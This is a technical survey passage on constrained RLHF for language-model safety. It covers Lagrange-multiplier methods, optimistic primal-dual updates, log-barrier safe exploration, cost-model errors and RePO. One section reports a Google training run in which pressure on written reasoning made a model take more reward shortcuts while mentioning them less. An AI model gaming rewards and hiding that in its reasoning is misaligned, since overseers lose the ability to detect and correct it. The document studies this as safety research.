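Huang and colleagues' one-shot method first finds λ by minimizing the same dual function that LARA later used. It then fine-tunes the model once with λ fixed, so the policy and λ can't keep adjusting to each other. But this λ is correct for the ideal policy, and the trained network may behave differently under it.

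Suppose that training in the example with β = 1 achieves only half of the intended change in the log-odds of a harmful answer. At λ = 1.55, the log-odds then fall from 0 to −0.55 instead of −1.10. The harmful share is 37% instead of 25%, and the average cost is −0.27, above the limit of −0.5. A developer who measured this cost could raise λ to 2.10, which would bring the harmful share to 25% even if training still achieved only half of the intended change.

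Zhang and colleagues make this kind of correction with a multi-shot method, which trains a policy for the current λ, measures how the trained network behaves, adjusts λ and trains again. They also bound the errors caused by the network's limitations. If the network can approximate any policy to within ν, the gap between the ideal constrained value and the best value of the network's dual problem is at most of order ν, while the error in meeting the constraint is at most of order √ν. Making ν 100 times smaller therefore reduces the bound on the constraint error only tenfold.

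The theorem shows that a flexible enough network needs no mixture, but it applies only to networks that come close to maximizing the Lagrangian for their λ. Finding such a network is a non-convex problem, and repeating a long fine-tuning run for every change in λ takes a lot of compute. Safe RLHF avoids these repeated runs by changing λ while the policy is still training.

### Why the last iterate can oscillate

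Updating both players at once can prevent either from settling, even when there is only one solution. Suppose one player chooses x to maximize x · y and the other chooses y to minimize it. The solution is x = y = 0. With a step size of α, ordinary gradient updates are

x_new = x + α · y and y_new = y − α · x.

Each update multiplies the players' distance from the solution by √(1 + α²), so they spiral outward around it. With α = 0.1, the distance grows by only about 0.5% per step, but after 1,000 steps it is 145 times what it was at the start. When the players' choices are bounded, the average of their positions can still approach the solution, which is why the guarantees for such methods often apply to the average.

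In constrained RLHF, the KL penalty dampens this motion by pulling the policy back toward the reference model. But the Lagrangian is still linear in λ, so nothing directly dampens the multiplier. Li, Ju and Shroff address this in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (February 2026).

Their method makes each player anticipate the other's next move. The algorithm stores a current policy and a current λ, and each round has two stages:

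1. Predict the next policy using the previous prediction of λ, and predict the next λ using the previous prediction of the policy.
2. Return to the stored policy and λ, and update each of them using the new prediction of the other.

For the x · y example, this is equivalent to replacing each gradient g_t with 2g_t − g_{t−1}, which extends the latest change in the gradient by one step. With α = 0.1, the distance from the solution now shrinks by about 0.5% per step, and after 1,000 steps the players are about 160 times closer to it.

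### The optimistic theorem and its assumptions

Li, Ju and Shroff prove that, if training can set response probabilities freely, the last policy π_t and multiplier λ_t satisfy

KL(π* ‖ π_t) + ‖λ* − λ_t‖² ≤ constant · ρ^(t−1), with ρ < 1.

Here π* and λ* are the solution, and the KL divergence is averaged over prompts. The bound shrinks by the same factor in every round and applies to the model a developer would release. But it can shrink slowly, and if ρ were 0.9999, halving it would take about 6,900 rounds.

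The theorem assumes that some policy meets every limit by a margin, that the reward and cost scores are bounded, and that the reference model gives every possible response at least some fixed probability p_min. Language models give almost every token a positive probability, but p_min is extremely small. With 50,000 possible tokens and responses of 100 tokens, it can be at most about 10^(−470), because the probabilities of all the responses add up to 1.

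A corollary extends the result to neural networks. It also assumes that the probabilities change gradually with the parameters, and that each update is close to the exact one. The policy then converges to a neighborhood of the best policy the network can represent, and the bound gains an error term of up to

2/(1 − ρ) · (error per update).

With ρ = 0.99, this multiplies the error of a single update by 200, so slow convergence also makes the final guarantee less precise. Nobody knows the size of this term for a real language model. The updates in the corollary also require the Fisher information matrix, which measures how the response probabilities change with each pair of parameters. For a model with seven billion parameters, this matrix would have about 5 × 10^19 entries.

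### Testing the optimistic method

The first test was a toy problem with two responses and no neural network. The policy could choose the more rewarding response at most 30% of the time, which is how often the reference model already chose it, so the best policy was the reference model itself. With β at 0.05 and both step sizes at 0.6, the ordinary method failed to converge, while the optimistic method reached the solution.

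This comparison depends on the step size. In a linear approximation near the solution, the ordinary method's distance from the solution grows by about 2% per step if both players update at once. With a step size of 0.1 for the multiplier, the distance would shrink by about 1% per step, because the KL penalty would then be strong enough to dampen the oscillation. A developer could therefore stabilize the ordinary method here by updating λ more slowly.

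In the other test, Li, Ju and Shroff trained a reproduction of Alpaca-7B on about 27,000 prompts with the first Beaver reward and cost models. They applied the optimistic update only to λ and trained the policy with PPO, as Safe RLHF does, so almost the only change from Safe RLHF was using 2g_t − g_{t−1} in the multiplier update. The optimistic version met the cost limit with a competitive reward, while the ordinary version ended training less safe. On held-out prompts, the optimistic version scored better on both reward and cost.

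The experiments used step sizes chosen to make the ordinary method unstable, including 0.5 for the multiplier, whereas the Safe RLHF team had used 0.04 for Beaver-v3. The results therefore show that the optimistic update handles large step sizes better, but not that it beats a carefully tuned version of the ordinary method. The evaluation also used the same reward and cost models as the training. The update is still worth trying because it takes almost no extra computation.

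### Primal-dual DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It uses the formula for the best policy in reverse. If π is the best policy for some reward r, then

r(y) = β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · log Z.

The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference between their rewards. DPO inserts this difference into the Bradley-Terry model and trains π to maximize the likelihood of the observed preferences.

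In October 2025, Du, Kong and Srikant extended this idea to a cost limit in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*. The difficulty is that annotators compare responses by helpfulness and by harmfulness separately, and nobody labels pairs according to r − λ · c. The method first trains a model π_r on the helpfulness pairs with ordinary DPO. It then trains the final policy on the harmfulness pairs by minimizing

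−log σ( (β/λ) · [ log(π(safer)/π_r(safer)) − log(π(more harmful)/π_r(more harmful)) ] ).

Written this way, the second stage is DPO on safety preferences, with the helpful model as the reference and β/λ as the strength of the KL penalty. A larger λ lets the policy move further from the helpful model. In the two-response example with β = 1, the helpful model gives the harmful answer 88% of the time, and λ = 1.55 reduces this to the required 25%.

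To update λ, the algorithm samples responses from the current policy and asks several people whether each one is harmful. It converts the share of "harmful" votes into a cost with the inverse of σ. If 12% of people call a response harmful, its estimated cost is ln(0.12/0.88) ≈ −2. The estimate is unreliable with few votes, because it is minus infinity if everyone votes "harmless".

Du, Kong and Srikant bound both the loss in value and the constraint violation. Part of each bound shrinks as 1/√K after K rounds, and the rest depends on the number of judgments and on how well the preference data cover possible responses. The guarantee applies to a policy drawn uniformly at random from the K rounds, so, as with a mixture of classifiers, the single policy that a developer draws and releases may still exceed the limit.

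The bound also contains the square root of the number of possible prompt-response pairs, because the theory treats each pair as a separate quantity to learn. For ordinary text, this number is enormous. A second algorithm avoids depending on the original data's coverage by collecting new preferences during training, but its bound still contains the number of possible pairs.

The guarantee does not cover the models that Du, Kong and Srikant tested. Most used a fixed λ of 1, 2, 3 or 4, and one started from the λ = 2 model and adjusted λ briefly, using a Beaver cost model instead of human votes. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, their models had a better balance of reward and cost than all the others, including Beaver-v3, which had done better on the Safe RLHF test prompts. The reward and cost scores again came from Beaver models. The results support training in two DPO stages, but they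 give little evidence about whether updating λ over many rounds would converge.

### Keeping every training policy within the limit

A method can converge to a safe policy after passing through many unsafe ones. This may be acceptable if only the final model is released, but reinforcement learning also uses earlier versions to generate responses, which people may have to read and judge. In November 2026, Chen, Huang and colleagues proposed in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that every policy used in training should meet the safety limit, a requirement they call SafeX-RLHF.

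Their algorithm replaces λ with a log barrier. If a policy is within the limit by a margin m, the objective is

reward + η · log(m),

with one such term for each limit. The logarithm falls toward minus infinity as m approaches zero, and its slope is η/m. With η = 0.1, the barrier has a slope of 0.2 at a margin of 0.5 and a slope of 10 at a margin of 0.01. This slope acts like a multiplier that grows before the policy reaches the limit, whereas a primal-dual method usually raises λ only after a violation.

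Each round has three steps:

1. People judge whether responses from the current policy are harmless. The algorithm estimates the margin from these votes and then uses a cautious lower bound in its place.
2. The algorithm changes the policy's parameters slightly in many random directions. People compare responses from the changed and unchanged policies, which shows the directions that improve helpfulness or harmlessness.
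3. The algorithm updates the policy with a step small enough that no margin shrinks by more than half.

In the second step, both policies use the same random seed, so their responses are identical until the policies choose different tokens. This makes the comparison much less noisy. The algorithm also replaces the inverse of σ with a straight line near 0 and 1, so that the estimated margin stays finite when votes are unanimous.

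Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy, including the slightly altered ones, satisfies the constraints. The proof requires that the starting policy be safe by a known margin and that, whenever constraints are close to being violated, some direction improves all of them at once. The guaranteed margin is c · η, where c is at most 1.5/18 ≈ 0.08 for one constraint but only about 0.00001 for three.

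The method requires an enormous number of human judgments to come within about ε of the best policy. The number grows as ε^(−8) + d⁵ · ε^(−7), where d is the number of trainable parameters. Halving ε multiplies the first term by 256, and doubling d multiplies the second by 32.

For the language-model experiment, Chen and colleagues therefore froze Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and trained an adapter with only eight parameters. Each run lasted 300 rounds and needed about 157 million judgments, which they simulated with the Beaver reward and cost models. The baseline was a primal-dual method that also learns from judgments without a reward model. The table shows averages or extremes over three runs.

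| | Log barrier | Primal-dual |
|---|---|---|
| Training iterates outside the limit | 0% | 43.5% |
| Worst margin | +0.025 | −0.51 |
| Final helpfulness (2.39 at the start) | 2.74 | 2.94 |

The baseline's result is direct evidence of the last-iterate problem in a language model. A developer who stopped the run at a random point would have had a 43.5% chance of getting a model that violated the limit. The problem also appeared in a small artificial problem with three limits, where about two-thirds of the primal-dual iterates violated at least one. Both experiments used noisy gradient estimates, and the language model had very few trainable parameters, so the share of violating iterates could be quite different for Safe RLHF with PPO.

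The primal-dual iterates that met the limit had an average helpfulness of 2.86, higher than the log barrier's 2.74. A developer who cares only about the released model might therefore do better by saving many versions during primal-dual training and choosing one that passes a separate test. The log barrier is more useful when the intermediate models could cause harm.

### Harm over repeated requests

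A policy that meets its limit exactly may still be unsafe when users can ask the same question many times. In the two-response example, the policy gives the harmful answer 25% of the time. If each response is drawn independently, a user who asks ten times has a 1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 94% chance of getting it at least once.

The KL penalty that makes a single best policy possible also keeps the probability of harm above zero. The formula for π_λ multiplies each reference probability by a positive number, so any response the reference model might give remains possible for every finite λ. At β = 1, reducing the harmful share of responses to 1% takes λ ≈ 3.3, and reducing it to 0.01% takes λ ≈ 5.6. Between these two policies, the average cost falls only from −0.98 to −0.9998, but the chance of at least one harmful answer in 100 requests falls from 63% to 1%. A limit on the average cost could distinguish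 the two policies only if the cost model were very accurate.

The effect of repetition also depends on how harm is spread over prompts. Dai and colleagues' annotators judged 2.45% of Beaver-v3's responses harmful, but very different patterns could produce that rate. The next table shows the share of prompts that would produce at least one harmful response under three such patterns.

| Pattern behind the 2.45% | 1 request | 10 requests | 100 requests |
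|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt has a 2.45% chance of a harmful response | 2.45% | 22% | 92% |
| A tenth of prompts have a 24.5% chance, the rest none | 2.45% | 9.4% | 10% |
| 2.45% of prompts always produce a harmful response | 2.45% | 2.45% | 2.45% |

A test with one response per prompt can't distinguish these patterns, however many prompts it contains. Refusals vary between samples in at least some models. Before its safety training, for example, Alpaca-7B gave both harmful and harmless responses to the same prompts. Measuring this variation in a finished model requires many responses to each prompt.

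Developers can reduce the randomness by lowering the sampling temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely token. If the first token decides between refusing and answering, a prompt with a 25% chance of harm becomes safe, but one with a 60% chance becomes harmful every time. Suppose half of all prompts have a 60% chance of harm and the other half have none. Lowering the temperature from 1 to zero then raises the overall share of harmful responses from 30% to 50%. A policy that meets a cost limit at one temperature may therefore violate it at another.

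## Learned cost models and fixed penalties (2025–2026)

The proxy-Lagrangian can set its multipliers by counting approvals, but constrained RLHF usually uses the cost model's score to update both the policy and the multipliers. A scoring error that distorts the policy's updates therefore also distorts the multipliers' updates.

### From scoring errors to harmful answers

To compare models from different rounds, Dai and colleagues trained a unified cost model on balanced data from all three Beaver rounds. They used it only for evaluation. On test data, it ranked 70.44% of pairs correctly and gave 85.83% of responses a cost with the correct sign.

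Suppose such a model is wrong equally often about harmful and harmless answers, and 50 of a policy's 1,000 answers are harmful. The model misses about 7 of the 50. If the developer replaces every flagged answer with a refusal, the measured rate of harm is zero and the true rate is 0.7%. About 135 harmless answers also become refusals.

Training can make the true rate much higher, because a harmful answer that the cost model misses keeps its full reward. Suppose harmful answers have a reward 2 points higher than harmless ones, perhaps because they answer a dangerous request in detail, and the missed ones have the same cost as harmless answers. By the formula for the best policy, training with β = 1 and a large λ nearly eliminates the flagged answers but multiplies the ratio of missed to harmless answers by e² ≈ 7.4, from 0.7 : 95 to 5.2 : 95. About 5.2% of answers are then harmful, slightly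 more than before training, while the measured rate is almost zero. With β = 0.5, the harmful share would be 29%.

Choosing the best of several responses has a similar effect. If the cost model misses the harm in 0.7% of responses, and those responses always have the highest combined score, the system returns one of them for 7% of requests when it picks from 10 responses and for 50% when it picks from 100.

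### Fairness limits with unreliable group labels

The closest parallel in fair classification is a fairness constraint on groups whose membership the developer has to guess. Lenders and internet companies often don't know their users' race, for example, so they may predict it from a surname or postcode. *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*, a 2022 paper, gives an example in which a classifier has a gap of 0.02 between predicted racial groups but more than 0.10 between the true ones.

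Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*, prove how large such an error can be. If a classifier meets its limits for the noisy groups, then for each true group j,

violation ≤ γ_j,

where γ_j bounds the total variation distance between the noisy group and the true one. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the noisy group is as large as the true one, the share of true members with a wrong label can serve as γ_j.

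The bound is tight. Suppose group A has 100 members, 10 of whom are labeled B, and 10 members of group B are labeled A. If the classifier approves 40 of the 90 correctly labeled members of A and all 10 members of B labeled A, the approval rate among people labeled A is 50%. If it also denies the 10 members of A labeled B, the true approval rate in group A is 40%. A limit that holds exactly for the labels is then off by 10 percentage points for the true group, which equals the share of wrong labels.

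How much a proxy group helps depends on the proxy and on the definition of fairness. In *Proxy Fairness*, Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2018) studied a classifier that recommends local businesses. They wanted it to recommend small, medium and large businesses in the same proportions as in the data. Without a correction, the average error was 9.28 percentage points. Correcting for the number of photos users had posted of each business, as a proxy for its size, reduced the error to 6.63 points, while correcting for actual size reduced it to 0.31. On the Adult data, correcting for gender reduced the same kind of error between races almost as much as correcting for race did, but it barely helped with equal opportunity. The paper also shows that a poor proxy can make a classifier both less accurate and less fair. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) repeats the warning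 that results for proxy groups can differ from those for the true groups.

Wang and colleagues offer two remedies:

- **Distributionally robust optimization** requires the limit to hold for every possible group within distance γ_j of the noisy one. This covers the true group, whichever of them it is.
- **Soft group assignments** use a small data set that contains both true and noisy labels. From it, the developer estimates how often each noisy label corresponds to each true group. The limit must then hold for the worst assignment of people to groups that agrees with these estimates.

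They tested both remedies on the Adult data and on Taiwanese credit-card data, with random errors in 10% to 50% of group labels. When the classifier relied on the noisy labels directly, its violations for the true groups grew with the noise, although it still met the limits for the noisy groups. Both remedies met the limits for the true groups on average at every noise level, but they made more classification errors. The first remedy made more errors than the second because it allows for cases that the data could rule out.

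These remedies only partly apply to language models. If a cost model mislabels a share ε of a policy's answers, the true rate of harm can exceed the measured rate by at most ε, which is the same kind of bound. But a lender's group labels stay the same while the classifier trains, so γ_j does as well. A language model writes new answers throughout training, and training can shift them toward the kind that the cost model mislabels. In the example above, the share of missed harmful answers rose from 0.7% before training to 5.2% afterwards, so a bound based on the ε measured at the start would no longer apply.

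### Limits on the learned score itself

Research on over-optimization shows that policies move toward a scorer's errors. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues that replaced human judges with a large "gold" reward model. This model labeled the preferences used to train smaller reward models, so the researchers could compare each small model's score with the "true" one. When they optimized a policy against a small model, the gold score rose at first but then often fell. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

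One response is to constrain optimization so that it stops before the gold score falls. Moskovitz and colleagues proposed this in 2023, and *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies a version with one learned reward model. The developer first trains policies to maximize reward without a KL penalty, and finds the reward at which the gold score peaks. The final policy must reach this reward while staying as close as possible to the reference model. If the gold score peaks at a reward of 4, for example, the constrained policy is trained to reach 4, whereas ordinary training might continue to 7.

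Safe RLHF's limit on cost also stops some optimization, because λ falls once the average cost is low enough. But a stricter limit, such as −3 instead of 0, requires lower scores and may push the policy into answers that the cost model scores inaccurately. Moskovitz and colleagues avoid this only because they choose their stopping point by comparing the learned score with a better one.

Another response resembles Wang and colleagues' robust optimization. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) selects the policy that does best under an adversarially chosen reward model, so the policy gains less from answers whose scores are uncertain. This protects against errors caused by too little data. It would help less if annotators consistently overlooked some kind of harm, since every plausible reward model would then contain the same error.

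### Certifiable Safe RLHF

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) change both the cost model and the penalty. They argue that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts more to alarming words than to meaning. In one of their examples, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock. The response says the character would need a lockpick and should call a locksmith, and Safe RLHF's cost model scores this response as unsafe.

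They also argue that a safe answer's cost can rise above zero if annotators rank it against even safer ones. Five answers give ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the rankings could outweigh the labels. In their calculation, an answer labeled safe gets a cost of about 0.1 when the safer answer's cost is fixed at −0.9.

This argument doesn't fit the loss that Dai and colleagues published, which includes both answers' safety labels in every comparison. The number of label terms therefore grows as fast as the number of ranking terms. In the same example, the terms that involve the less safe answer's cost C are

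−log σ(C + 0.9) − log σ(−C),

which are lowest at C = −0.45, on the correct side of zero.

The new cost model is a classifier that learns only from "safe" or "unsafe" labels and scores each answer between 0 and 1. Pandit and colleagues built it by retraining the last six layers of Llama-2-7B-chat on 2,500 labeled prompts and answers, many of which contain alarming words in harmless contexts. An answer counts as unsafe if it contains information that could help someone do harm, whatever the user's apparent intent.

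To compare the two designs on equal terms, they also trained theirs on the Safe RLHF data and tested both on 1,000 held-out answers.

| Cost model | Safe answers scored as safe | Unsafe answers scored as unsafe | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 44 of 466 | 534 of 534 | 57.8% |
| New design | 444 of 466 | 526 of 534 | 97.0% |

The old model's accuracy here is far below the 84.5% to 95.6% that Dai and colleagues measured for their three training models. A difference this large suggests the two teams used different versions of the model or different cut-offs. All of the old model's errors in this test were false alarms, which make a policy less helpful, whereas the new design missed eight unsafe answers.

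The success of a plain classifier is surprising because Dai and colleagues found that using one as the cost improved harmlessness much less than their own design did. But the classifiers were trained on different data, and Pandit and colleagues also used a different penalty, so these results don't show which type of cost model is better.

### Fixed and adaptive penalties

The other change replaces the adaptive multiplier with a fixed λ and a penalty that applies only above the limit:

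maximize J_R(π) − λ · max(J_C(π), 0).

J_C(π) is the average cost minus the limit. A rectified penalty stops rewarding lower costs once the policy meets the limit, unlike the fixed weights that Dai and colleagues tested.

In the two-response example from the previous section, with β = 1, the limit allowed the harmful answer 25% of the time, and an ordinary penalty produced this share only at λ ≈ 1.55. The next table compares the best policies under the two kinds of penalty.

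| λ | Harmful share, ordinary penalty | Harmful share, rectified penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.55 | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 2% | 25% |
| 10 | Almost 0% | 25% |

With a rectified penalty, any λ of 1.55 or more gives the right policy, so the developer doesn't need to find the exact value. There is also no multiplier to oscillate. However, the penalty switches on and off abruptly at the limit, so noisy estimates of the average cost can still make training unsteady, especially when λ is large.

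Pandit and colleagues prove that the best policy for this objective earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the limit, and that its average cost exceeds the limit by at most

R_max/λ,

where R_max is the largest possible reward. They state this for rewards between −R_max and R_max, but their proof also needs the best policy within the limit to have a nonnegative average reward. Without that assumption, the bound doubles. The theorem also leaves out the KL penalty that they use in training.

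The bound is loose for practical values of λ. If rewards range from 0 to 10 and λ is 30, the average cost may exceed the limit by up to 0.33, a third of the cost model's scale. Reducing this bound to 0.01 requires a λ of 1,000. The table shows that the actual excess can be much smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The fixed penalty still needs tuning. Pandit and colleagues chose λ by trying several values. With λ between 3 and 10, the model still gave many unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around safety training. With λ at 30, the cost model scored every answer as safe, but helpfulness dropped sharply. If the penalty only enforced the limit, raising λ should not have reduced helpfulness so much. Either the smaller values were too low to enforce the limit, or training didn't find the best policy.

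### What the results and the certificate cover

To separate the effects of the two changes, Pandit and colleagues trained a policy with each combination of cost model and penalty. Human evaluators then judged the policies' answers to randomly selected prompts from the team's own evaluation set.

| Cost model | Penalty | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adaptive | 64.0% | 59.2% |
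| Safe RLHF | Fixed, rectified | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New | Adaptive | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New | Fixed, rectified | 93.6% | 90.3% |

Changing the cost model alone helped more than changing the penalty alone. Making both changes raised the safe share by 29.6 points, while the separate gains add up to only 17.6. This may be because a rectified penalty does nothing below the limit, so it works well only with a cost model whose cut-off is accurate. However, the test favors the new method because the prompts come from the same collection as the new cost model's training data.

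In a larger comparison on 1,172 prompts, people preferred the new method's answers to Safe RLHF's 54% of the time for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness, counting ties as half. The new method was also compared with SACPO, which trains for helpfulness and safety in successive stages without an adaptive multiplier. It won 60% on helpfulness and 52% on harmlessness, though the harmlessness difference is small enough to be chance.

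In the most useful test for judging the certificate, human experts checked the answers that the new cost model had scored as safe. The model approved 898 of the new policy's answers to 1,000 prompts, and the experts judged 56 of those unsafe. So even if the developer had blocked every flagged answer, about 6% of the rest would have been unsafe. The model approved 786 of the Safe RLHF policy's answers, and 72 of those (9%) were unsafe. Training against the new cost model therefore didn't raise the share of unsafe answers among those it approved. These counts leave out the flagged answers, so they don't show what fraction of all unsafe answers the model missed.

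"Certifiable" thus refers to the average score from a learned cost model, for a policy that maximizes the objective exactly. The certificate doesn't cover the policy that training produces or bound the share of answers that people would judge harmful. HC-RLHF's safety test applies to the trained policy, but it also depends on a learned score. The convergence theorem in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* also concerns learned scores.

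### Combined rewards at OpenAI and a training run at Google

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a single reward for safety and helpfulness. It penalizes unsafe answers in proportion to their severity and rewards both direct help and indirect help, such as pointing the user to a safer alternative. The model learns to judge whether its answer is safe instead of deciding from the request alone whether to refuse. For example, it might answer a question about a chemical with a general explanation but not say how to make the chemical.

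GPT-5 was safer than o3, an earlier model trained to refuse, on requests that could serve harmless or harmful purposes. Its remaining failures were less severe, and it was substantially more helpful. Comparing the models in actual use can't isolate the effect of the reward because they differ in other ways, but the researchers also found improvements in controlled experiments.

Unlike a binary safe/unsafe label, a penalty based on severity gives the policy an incentive to replace a very harmful answer with a mildly harmful one. Pandit and colleagues list the lack of such gradations as a limitation of their cost model. A combined reward, however, has no separate limit on the rate of harm, and any errors in the safety score enter the reward directly.

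A training run at Google shows how pressure on a model's written reasoning can hide a behavior without stopping it. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's analysis of the run from the Gemini 4 Argon safety report. Google used the run to estimate what happens when training acts directly on the reasoning, and looked for shortcuts, which are ways to score well without doing the task as intended. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

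If the 26% increase applies to the number of shortcuts, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The number mentioned in the reasoning fell from 89 to 80, which would have looked like a small improvement to someone who counted only those, but the number not mentioned rose from 11 to 46.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. Google measured the effect in one small run that was not part of any production model, so its size could differ elsewhere. A cost model that reacts to alarming words could have a similar effect on answers, since a policy can lower its cost by rewording a harmful answer.

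### Letting human judgments set the multiplier

As a remedy, the fairness research suggests training the policy with the cost model but setting λ from fresh judgments by people or a stronger model. The proxy-Lagrangian method works the same way, except that it sets λ from the exact count. Using the judgments only to set λ, a single number, also limits how far the policy can exploit the judges' mistakes.

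The remedy works well if the cost model ranks answers correctly but puts the cut-off in the wrong place. The judgments then show too much harm, λ rises, and the policy moves to answers with lower costs, which are safer because the ranking is correct.

It works less well if the cost model misses some harmful answers and scores them as very safe. Suppose again that harmful answers have a reward advantage of 2 and β is 1, and that harmless answers have a cost of −3. The table shows the factor by which training multiplies the probability of a missed harmful answer relative to that of a harmless one.

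| Cost of the missed answer | λ = 0.5 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.1 | 0.05 |
| −3 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| −4 | 12 | 55 |

Raising λ nearly eliminates the near miss, but it doesn't reduce harmful answers that look as safe as a harmless one, and it makes those that look even safer much more common. The proxy-Lagrangian avoids this problem because its proxy, unlike a learned cost, is guaranteed never to be smaller than the true violation, so reducing the proxy far enough must bring the classifier within the true limit.

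Human judgments are also expensive. If the limit on harmful answers is 1% and the true rate is 2%, a sample of 400 answers contains 8 harmful ones on average, with a standard deviation of about 3. Fifty updates of λ, each using a new sample of this size, would take 20,000 judgments, and more if several people have to judge each answer because they often disagree. Using a stronger model as the judge would be cheaper, but it may make some of the same errors as the cost model.

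A developer can reduce the expense by checking samples of flagged and approved answers separately, much as Wang and colleagues use a small set of true labels to correct many noisy ones. Suppose the cost model flags 3% of answers, and people find 80% of the flagged answers and 1% of the approved ones harmful. The true rate of harmful answers is then 0.03 × 80% + 0.97 × 1% ≈ 3.4%. The developer has to repeat the check as the policy changes, because the error rates change with it.

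Some experiments in the previous section based λ or a barrier on judgments of harm, but they used Beaver models to simulate the judges, so they don't show how well this works with real people. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style guide, recommends testing the finished system with held-out human judgments and adversarial prompts. These tests would reveal missed harm only after training, while judgments collected during training would reveal it sooner. If λ keeps rising and people still find too many harmful answers, the developer should label those answers and retrain the cost model, as the Beaver team did between rounds, instead of raising λ further.

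## Average limits and harm on single prompts (2024–2026)

Safe RLHF limits only the average cost, so it would allow some harmful answers even with a perfect cost model. If four answers have a cost of −1 and a fifth has a cost of 3, the average is −0.2, and the policy meets a limit of zero although one answer in five is harmful. Peng and colleagues call this safety compensation, because very cautious answers to some prompts make up for dangerous answers to others. Their remedy, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), which appeared at NeurIPS in 2025, gives the policy no credit for extra caution.

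### How prompts affect one another

Safe RLHF subtracts λ · C from the reward, where C is the answer's cost, so lowering a safe answer's cost from −1 to −2 increases the reward as much as lowering a harmful answer's cost from 3 to 2. Training may therefore make safe answers even more cautious and leave harmful ones unchanged.

Prompts also interact through λ. In the earlier two-response example, a refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −1, while the harmful answer has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1. If all prompts are like this and β is 1, a limit of zero leads to λ = 1 and a harmful answer half the time. Now replace a fifth of the prompts with cooking questions whose answers always have a cost of −5. If p is the probability of the harmful answer on the remaining prompts, the average cost is

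0.8 · (2p − 1) + 0.2 · (−5) = 1.6p − 1.8,

which is below zero for any p. The multiplier falls to zero, and p rises to 88%. The model has become more dangerous on risky prompts because the developer added harmless ones.

Trained models can also meet a limit on average while some of their answers exceed it. Peng and colleagues found that a released Safe RLHF version of Alpaca-7B had an average cost of −12.50 on test prompts, yet 9.4% of its answers had a positive cost. In their own Safe RLHF runs, about a third of the answers in each batch were still unsafe near the end of training. The number of unsafe answers could rise once the average was within the limit.

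### What RePO changes

RePO returns to the aim that Dai and colleagues stated before they switched to an average: no answer to any prompt should have a positive cost. It expresses this aim as

E[max(C(x, y), 0)] = 0.

Safe answers count as zero here, so they can't offset harmful ones. In the example with five answers, the average of the positive parts is 3/5 = 0.6, and the violation is visible. The rectified penalty of Pandit and colleagues would be zero, because they take the average first and max(−0.2, 0) = 0.

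In each round, the policy answers a batch of prompts and the cost model sorts the answers into safe and unsafe. For safe answers, the update increases only the reward. For unsafe ones, it increases (R − λ · C)/(1 + λ). The multiplier then follows

λ_new = min(λ + α · average of max(C, 0), λ_max).

Because the average can't be negative, λ never falls. This prevents the oscillation that can disrupt primal-dual training, but if the cost model wrongly flags harmless answers for a while, λ can't come back down afterward.

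Peng and colleagues prove that the strict problem is equivalent to a game in which one player chooses the policy and the other chooses λ. If a policy ever gives a harmful answer, raising λ can make its penalty arbitrarily large, so only policies that never give one can be optimal. The theorem doesn't show that training finds such a policy. The usual duality theory doesn't show this either, because it requires a policy that is strictly below the limit, and no policy can have an average positive part below zero.

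In the two-response example, the best policy under RePO's penalty gives the harmful answer with probability σ(2 − λ). This probability is 12% at λ = 4 and 0.7% at λ = 7, but it is above zero for every finite λ. The multiplier therefore keeps rising until harmful answers stop appearing in the batches or it reaches the cap, which was 15 for Alpaca-7B and 80 for Llama-3.2-3B.

Kim, Kim and colleagues avoid λ. They show that, under mild assumptions, the best policy for the original safety objective can be written explicitly, and their method, SafeDPO, directly optimizes an equivalent objective.

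### Results against Safe RLHF

Peng and colleagues trained both models on the Safe RLHF prompts with the first Beaver reward and cost models. They compared RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO. The Beaver models scored answers to held-out Safe RLHF prompts. GPT-4o judged answers to 516 prompts, about 100 of which came from the same source.

| Model and method | Change in reward | Average cost | Safe (Beaver) | Safe (GPT-4o) |
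|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

RePO produced more safe answers than any other method on both models, and its average reward rose slightly while Safe RLHF's fell. GPT-4o's ratings make it unlikely that RePO merely exploited errors in the Beaver cost model.

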